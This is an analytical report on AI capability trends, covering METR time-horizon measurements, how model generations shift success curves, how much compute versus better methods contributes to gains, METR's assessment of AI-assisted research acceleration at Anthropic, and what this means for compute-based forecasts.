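| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a work week | – |

All rows except the last use the 1.1 suite, which is why GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes in the first series. The rows up to Opus 4.5 also predate March 2026, when METR fixed a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated recent horizons. The fix shortened those horizons by up to 20%.

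The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite has too few tasks that those models fail. It contains nothing longer than 30 hours. Of 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data for estimating where its curve falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is why she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

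A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR excluded those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. On one of them, training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The scores are probably genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at such optimisation work. But most models' horizons barely change without the public tasks. If that is true of Opus 4.5, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only about 1.4-fold on the private tasks, compared with about 2.4-fold on the full suite.

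The human times are another weak point, and a growing one. Among tasks of eight hours or more, the share with only an estimated human time rose from 57% in the first series to 84% in Time Horizon 1.1. Even if some estimates are too high and others too low, the tasks that look longest will tend to be those with overestimated times, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

METR tried to measure how errors in the task durations affect the horizons by adding more random errors and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero error. The result suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A cruder check, counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent horizons by 10–15%.

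Such errors affect individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that varies with task difficulty could also change the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an average professional's, and the series would understate how quickly horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

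METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a result of "at least 16 hours." METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on its task suite is unreliable, so this result is best read as meaning that the model was too capable for the suite to measure accurately.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the longer tasks in the November update. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that it and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. This fits the trend, since doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours seven months later. The 12-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much the models improved.

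Horizons on real work appear to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

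The 33-fold gap doesn't mean that METR's numbers are wrong by that factor. Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from overall benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. METR and OpenAI may also count time differently. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on problems from METR's code, so if OpenAI's staff judge duration by how long the work would take them, that alone could explain much of the gap. The rest would come from real work being messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The slower growth is harder to explain away, because a constant difference in who does the timing wouldn't affect the growth rate.

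### Do new generations shift the curve or tilt it?

METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, so its published horizons can be used to check whether the curves have tilted. The steeper the curve, the closer together a model's 50% and 80% horizons lie. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.386, which gives

slope per tenfold increase in duration = −1.386 / log₁₀(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

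The table applies this to models from the first series.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.5 | −1.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4.4 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5.2 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 5.4 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10.6 | −1.3 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon grew 32-fold, from 5.4 minutes to 173, and the slope hardly changed. That is very nearly a parallel shift, like the one between generations in the work-task survey. (These slopes are steeper than the −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, probably because they pooled all the models.)

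A parallel shift in log-odds can still add very different amounts to the success rate at different task lengths. These are the values on the two fitted curves:

| Task duration | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 79.7% | 98.6% | +18.9 points |
| 10 minutes | 37.8% | 91.3% | +53.5 points |
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 70.6% | +58.1 points |
| 8 hours | 2.6% | 30.1% | +27.5 points |

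GPT-4 could already do most one-minute tasks, so the newer model had little room to improve on them. The newer model still usually failed on eight-hour tasks. The largest gains were on tasks of intermediate length, and each further generation shifts these gains towards longer tasks. In the work-task survey, the gains were much more even because all the success rates were fairly close to 50%.

Opus 4.5 is the exception in the slope table, with a clearly flatter curve. Anthropic's newer models may hold up unusually well on long tasks, but the flatness more likely comes from failures on short tasks, at least for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6. That model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, and its 50% horizon was about 11 times as long. When METR recalculated both with perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours,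 which reduced the ratio to about 4.

METR also found that a single slope shared by all models best predicts results on unseen tasks, which supports the same conclusion. With about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model adds more error from noise than it removes by capturing real differences, so the true slopes may still differ. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If newer generations had steadily flatter curves, the 50% horizons would have grown faster than the 80% horizons.

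### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

Even if generations shift the curve in parallel, doublings of the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. How much depends on how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer, which Nguyen and Fithian estimated from METR's 228 tasks and 26 models.

They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. In their model,

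log-odds of success = α − β × difficulty

where α is the ability of the AI model and β is the same for all of them. The difficulty of a task is a function of its human time, f(log₂ T), plus random amounts for the family of similar tasks it belongs to and for the task itself. METR's usual method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as it never went down.

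The nearly flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes has a large effect on how horizons grow. Suppose a new model gains 0.3 in log-odds on every task. Where making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds by only 0.3, this gain makes the horizon ten times longer. Where it lowers them by 1.9, the horizon becomes only 1.4 times longer.

The bent curve predicted left-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis revises the earlier part of the trend more than the latest horizons.

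Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, the points almost exactly matched METR's chart (R² = 0.996). The time horizons they estimated matched it less well. Readers can therefore trust METR's chart as a record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

These results only cover tasks of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian stress that there is no reason to expect the same pattern for longer tasks, since the curve could become flat again or much steeper. Doubling a model's horizon from 20 to 40 hours could take only a minor improvement if the difficulty of software tasks barely rises over that range, but would be a major achievement if it rises sharply. Nobody has yet published such a curve for the range that includes GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon.

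The same reanalysis shows that duration leaves out much of what determines whether a model succeeds at a task. METR runs each model several times on each task. If duration alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of these sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. A model tends to either succeed consistently or fail consistently at a given task, for reasons that have little to do with how long the task would take a person.

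### Do newer models gain most on harder tasks?

A new generation of models could help most on hard tasks without helping most on long ones, because difficulty and duration are different. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether new generations help most on hard tasks. The group, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used results from ten models on a set of hacking puzzles.

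Every model had the same tools and the same very large token budgets, and could resubmit answers many times. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. They measured each task's difficulty by the median success rate across all the models. They then used a regression to estimate how reach grew from one generation to the next, and whether it grew more on harder tasks.

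| Benchmark | Effect of a newer generation on reach | How the effect changes on easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | +0.488 | −0.760, significant |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +0.631 | −0.779, significant |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +0.248 | −0.383, significant |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | +0.035 | −0.042 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +0.188 | 0.000 |
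| HealthBench (medical advice) | +0.097 | +0.051 |

Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks. A negative number in the last column means that the gains were concentrated on harder tasks, which was true of four benchmarks, and significantly so of three.

This can be consistent with the parallel shift in METR's data, because the regression measures gains in percentage points, and easy tasks leave little room for improvement. Suppose an older model completes 95% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and a new model adds 1 to the log-odds of success on both. The new model completes 98% of the easy tasks and 54% of the hard ones, so the same shift in log-odds produces a gain of 3 points on the easy tasks and 24 on the hard ones.

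The measure of difficulty also creates some of the pattern. A task that only the newest models can solve counts as hard because the older models' failures lower its median success rate. Rating difficulty independently of the models' results would make the test fairer.

None of these benchmarks ranks its tasks by human time, so we can't tell from the results whether newer generations help more on longer tasks. Difficulty is not a reliable measure of length, since a specialist may need only ten minutes to answer an extremely hard, obscure question, while routine work on a large program may take a week even if every step is easy. SWE-Bench Pro is probably the closest to METR's longer tasks because it involves repairs to real software. Its gains were small and spread almost evenly.

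Raising the inference budget on FrontierMath from one million tokens to ten million increased success by about 12 points on average. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small budget can therefore miss part of what a new generation adds.

One of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, is a long simulated attack on a computer network, with 32 steps. Each of five models could use up to 100 million tokens on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped making progress early, apparently because it wasn't capable enough to get further with more tokens. Mythos Preview, the newest, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the attack. The other three models, two of them from early 2026, were still improving when their tokens ran out.

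### How much depends on written reasoning?

If long-task ability depends on inference compute, a model should do far worse when it has to answer immediately. Researchers tested this by switching off GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and running it on 37 benchmarks of mathematics, puzzles, code, languages and other subjects. They then calculated its 50% horizon from estimates of how long a person takes to solve each problem.

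This attempt had the same problem as METR's, which was that the suite had too few long problems that the model failed. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest problem in the suite. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

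The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Astra might well solve some two-hour problems without reasoning, in which case the true horizon is longer. On the other hand, leaving out the benchmarks it had mastered gave a horizon of only 9 minutes. A single number also obscures how much horizons varied between benchmarks, from 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to nearly three hours for spotting sabotage in another AI's actions.

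Even so, METR found that with reasoning and tools, Astra can do software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, which is 60 to 160 times as long as the 15 to 40 minutes above. Not all of this difference comes from reasoning, because METR's tasks also let the model run programs, see the results and try again, and they cover different subjects. The comparison shows that long-task ability depends heavily on what a model does between reading a task and handing in its answer, including written reasoning.

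A cleaner test kept the problems the same and changed only the amount of computation. The researchers added the numbers 1 to 500 after each question. These numbers contain no information about the problem, but processing them gives the network extra computation before it answers. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 90%. The effect was much smaller on expert science questions, and on one test of numerical strategy Astra did worse with the added numbers.

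Reasoning doesn't account for the whole gain between generations, however. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 3 minutes without written reasoning, although its interval ran from under a minute to an hour. With neither model reasoning in writing, Astra scored 19.5 points higher on average across the 37 benchmarks. It scored 77% to GPT-5.5's 39% on the competition problems, and 55% to 1% on a set of visual pattern puzzles.

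### Work that needs judgement

In its November update, METR also tested models on work that nobody can check quickly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks resemble parts of AI research, where choosing what to measure or which argument to believe can matter more than writing the code. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, so the methods behind much of the recent progress in coding may improve it less. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

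The result shows that current models perform poorly on this kind of work, but it doesn't show that new generations have stopped helping. If every design fails, an older model and a newer one get the same score, even if the newer one came much closer to succeeding. Two tasks are also a small sample of the work that requires judgement.

In the work-task survey, newer models kept their advantage on long tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a training programme. But the survey's standard was much lower than METR's. Workers judged whether a manager would accept a short text, while METR's researchers judged whether they would use the evaluation in their own work.

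## How much of a generation's gain comes from compute?

Growth in training compute probably produced a large share of the best models' gains on exam-style tests between 2022 and 2025, although a published figure of 80–90% looks too high. The evidence for long tasks is only indirect. A newer model that beats a larger one may well have taken more compute to build, so such results don't show that compute matters little.

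### Compute that model size doesn't show

Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained the older model on 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion. By the usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens), training the older model took 8.4 × 10²³ operations and training the newer one took 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is 7.5 times as many. Comparing the two therefore rules out size as the reason for any improvement, but not compute.

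Most changes between generations are like this. They leave the parameter count alone and use compute somewhere else.

| Change | Raises the parameter count? | Raises pretraining compute? | Other compute it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Yes | Yes | More for every answer |
| More training text | No | Yes | Little |
| Better text or network design | No | No | Experiments to find what works |
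| More reinforcement learning | No | No | Generating and scoring attempts |
| Longer reasoning | No | No | More for every answer |
| Distillation | No | Only for the small model | Training the larger model |

In the work-task survey, the effects of everything below the first row fall mostly under "new".

Reinforcement learning may have been especially important for long tasks. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes part of the difference to developers using far more compute for reinforcement learning. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

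Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning goes from 1% of it to 50% over two years. Its compute for reinforcement learning would then grow 16 × 50 = 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, reinforcement learning's share can only double once more, so its compute can't grow much faster than the total. METR's November 2026 figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet.

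### How much did compute add on a knowledge test?

Mertens, who also led the work-task survey, has tried to separate the effects of compute and methods directly. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, corrected for random guessing. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering.

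Their regression is

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times as much training compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 60% to 77%. The period effect, which captures improvements shared by the whole field, is 0.692 higher in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than in the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Since 0.692/0.789 = 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, the shared improvements raised the log-odds as much as multiplying training compute by about 7.5 would. The two Llama models happen to differ in compute by the same factor.

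The researchers then break down two changes over the period. The first is from the best model at the start of the data to the best at the end. The second is between two models that both score just above 15%, the later of which used far less compute.

| Contribution, in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
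| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

On these numbers, compute alone more than accounts for the rise at the frontier from 30% to 85%. The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, is compute's share of a model's whole performance, measured from a very weak model, not its share of the gain between generations. The published coefficients reproduce the shares for Llama 2 70B (77%) and GPT-4.5 (88%) if the starting point is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 800,000 times fewer than Llama 2 70B.

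There is good reason to think that compute's contribution is overstated. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 operations, about 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If this one is ten times too high, compute contributed about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and most of the odd −1.3 in the table disappears.

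Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson repeated the analysis without the uncertain estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model at the end. Compute then contributes 1.5. But the 10^25.8 operations they list for DeepSeek-V3 fit the formula only if N is all 671 billion of its parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 37 billion of them per token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. With the same coefficient, that cuts the contribution of compute from 1.5 to about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. (This is a rough correction, because fixing the compute of every such model would also change the coefficient.)

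Extra compute also seems to add less among large models. When the leading developers' models are split at the median, a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.096 to the log-odds in the lower half but only 0.467 in the upper half. With the upper-half slope, the rise in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5, and shared methods would be equivalent to about 50 times more compute instead of 7.5 times.

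The second comparison has the opposite problem, because it counts some gains from compute as gains from methods. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by trimming a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. Minitron 4B appears to need 50 times less compute than Flan-UL2, Google's older model, for about the same score, but its figure of 10^21.4 operations covers only the training after trimming and leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

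Even a perfect version of this study would not isolate model size, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The study also tests models on short exam questions. On a second test, competition mathematics, compute again mattered most at the frontier, and shared methods helped as much as using 11 times more compute. Neither test requires a model to stay on track through a long task.

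### Do better methods depend on scale?

If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, its benefit can't be cleanly divided between method and compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this to be true of the most important improvement of the past decade.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models and removed one improvement at a time, such as a better optimiser or a newer way of marking word positions. Most of these improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together, including the change of network design, they made training 7.9 times more efficient at small scale, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

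The rest of the gain seems to come from methods whose value grows with scale. The main one is the move from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which all the leading language models now use. A model's prediction error, above an unavoidable minimum, falls roughly as a power of compute:

error ∝ compute^(−k)

Suppose the old design has k = 0.08 and the new one has k = 0.10. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to the new one's compute raised to the power 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. The new design's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, each time its compute grows tenfold.

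In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Improvement | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
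| All the others | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The first two improvements make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale because the factors multiply. The 352 figure is extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters. But when the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the first two improvements still accounted for most of the gain.

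It makes little sense to divide the gain between the transformer and the extra compute, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is small when compute is very limited and becomes much larger as compute grows.

Recent methods don't necessarily work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the improvements made since 2017, and the modern one's advantage was about the same at every scale they tested. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested whether compute had become more valuable over time in their data, which start long after the transformer was introduced. The estimated value of a tenfold increase in compute rose by 0.160 between the first and last periods, with a standard error of 0.193, so the true value may not have changed or may have risen by well over half.

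The two studies are consistent if the transformer was an unusual case. How much the improvements most relevant to long tasks contribute remains an open question, because Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data, and their study excludes reinforcement learning and reasoning. They measured how well a model predicts text, which resembles a day's work even less than an exam does. As the running-sum experiments showed, small differences in accuracy can become large differences over a long chain, so a factor that accounts for 50% of the gain in text prediction may account for a different share of the gain in time horizon.

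Their results also complicate the idea of effective compute, because an estimate of it means little unless readers know which older methods it uses for comparison. Mixture-of-experts designs use about half the compute of ordinary transformers at every scale, so a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models shows no progress in methods after the first model when measured against ordinary transformers. The same series shows methods improving by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs.

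### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI tried both routes within a few months. GPT-4.5 (February 2025) relied mainly on a much larger pretraining run. The reasoning models o1 (previewed in September 2024) and o3 (April 2025) relied on reinforcement learning that trained them to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4.5 had the highest MMLU-Pro score of any non-reasoning model in its period. It performed worse for its estimated compute than OpenAI's models typically do, possibly only because the estimate is too high. The estimate is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, four times an outside guess of the compute used for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out more than a year later.

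Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as about ten times more pretraining compute would have, though each answer costs much more. When Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, including o1, they found that frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

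On long tasks, the change of method probably helped more than a tenfold increase in compute would have, since no difference in model size lengthened the running-sum chains as much as the step from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 did. The gain can't be credited to method alone, though, because reasoning models also use more compute, both in reinforcement learning and in every answer.

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought there were reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs could bring horizons to eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. He wrote that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, but that none of this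 had produced a very large jump.

Greenblatt did see some acceleration, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He thought this could be a one-time bump from o3, and that progress might then return to near its historical rate. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, similarly describes o1 and o3 as the surprising releases after GPT-4 and the others as incremental.

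This evidence suggests that larger training runs did not bring sudden gains on long tasks in that period. Compute may still have mattered, because steady growth in compute would produce steady progress, which is roughly what Greenblatt saw. His assessment also predates the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic.

### What is known about Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, probably combined a larger training run with new methods. It scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, and its time horizon was too long for METR to measure reliably.

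Anthropic has disclosed little about the reasons for the jump. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying the gains it can identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", a conclusion it reached after interviewing the people involved. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but withheld the rest from the public as sensitive research.

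This statement is about whether people or AI models made the advances, so it doesn't settle whether the gains came from methods or from compute. For example, a human discovery might have made a much larger pretraining run worthwhile, in which case the gains would have required both the method and the compute.

Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count, training text or training compute. The essay's guess is about 10²⁷ operations, based on how much computing Anthropic had overall. That would be close to the long-run trend for the largest training runs across the industry, but it could still be a big step for Anthropic. Leaked material described a new tier of models, Capybara, as larger than the Opus tier, which supports that possibility.

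If scale caused much of the jump, a similar jump might not happen again soon. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. There are now more data points.

### Why did Anthropic's progress speed up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of compute. METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

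The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
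| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3–3 times |

METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

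METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. These views are compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos.

The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI assistance would then account for 0.72/1.9, or about 38%, of current progress. Training compute can contribute as much as before without causing any acceleration, as long as it keeps growing at its old rate.

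Outsiders can't check the 80%, so they have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They cover estimates of progress in methods, which would bear most directly on how much of the gain comes from compute. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and, to its credit, disclosed how much was redacted.

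The assessment is also about benchmark scores, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The assessment has little bearing on the work-task survey, whose newest models came out in August 2025, before the acceleration. The AI assistance that METR describes therefore can't explain those models' advantage on long tasks.

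### AI assistance also needs compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute that isn't counted in the final training run. METR's finding about training compute therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic also sped up by running more experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. He uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

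If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company that spends its money well will also give them about K times as much compute, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. In logarithms, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. If we split METR's 80% in the same proportions, AI assistance accounts for 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute for 36%.

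This calculation estimates what Anthropic should have done and doesn't measure what it did. Chips are scarce, and compute for experiments has to come from training or from serving customers. If Anthropic couldn't expand its experiments that fast, AI assistance accounts for a larger share. Even so, Tadepalli is right that the public evidence has a gap, because ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out compute as a cause.

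Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same idea but keeps compute growing at its old rate. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. To double that to four while compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, which is three times their old rate. If methods already contributed twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

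Since experiments need compute too, she estimates that researchers must be working about 4 to 9 times as fast to achieve this, and perhaps 10 times as fast now that the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

The staff's figure is hard to reconcile with Tadepalli's assumption. If labour and experiment compute had both grown twelvefold, methods in his model should be improving about twelve times as fast, far more than the two or three times that METR's result implies. Either experiment compute grew much less than labour, or the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or ideas have become much harder to find. Anthropic could help narrow down these explanations by publishing how much compute it uses for experiments.

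## What does this mean for forecasts built on compute trends?

The finding that size helps less on long tasks directly affects only forecasts that extrapolate the number of parameters. The main forecasting models instead start from training compute, effective compute or release dates. The most important factor for them is the share of AI progress that would slow if compute growth slowed. If compute growth halved, time horizons that now double every 3.6 months might double every 4.8 or 7.2 months, depending on that share.

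### What forecasters extrapolate

| Quantity | What raises it | How the size finding applies |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Larger networks | Directly: expect smaller gains on long tasks than on short ones |
| Training compute | Larger networks, more text, more reinforcement learning | Only to the compute that goes into extra parameters |
| Effective compute | All of the above, plus better methods | Indirectly |
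| Release date | Everything that changes between generations | Only if the mix of causes changes |

A compute trend doesn't show how developers divide compute between larger networks, more text and other uses. The work-task survey's result about size is only about making networks larger.

Forecasters who use effective compute treat extra compute and better methods as interchangeable, but in the survey their relative benefits depend on task length. Being large and being new help an old small model equally on 73-minute tasks, so a scale based on those tasks would give both improvements the same effective compute. On 40-hour tasks, being large adds 3.8 points and being new adds 8.5. A single number therefore can't capture both improvements if the forecast has to cover short and long tasks.

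The AI Futures Project, whose own forecasting model relies on effective compute, has a related doubt. It points out that effective compute is meaningless without a measure of capability for comparing models, and says that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Forecasts based on release dates avoid this problem because they don't depend on a claim about what causes progress. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so the exponential trend is purely an observed pattern. That makes the trend harder to dismiss as an artefact of the method, but a forecaster can't use it alone to predict what will happen if one of its causes weakens.

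### From compute growth to time horizons

The most explicit link between compute and METR's trend comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin with two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to run more experiments, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

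For methods to improve at a steady percentage rate, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E, which gives

horizon growth = ε × (training compute growth + (λ/β) × experiment compute growth)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other. (Growth is logarithmic here, so halving it turns a fourfold annual increase into a twofold one.)

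This strict proportionality assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in methods. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute. But the calculation leaves out research done by AI, and the paper explicitly excludes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

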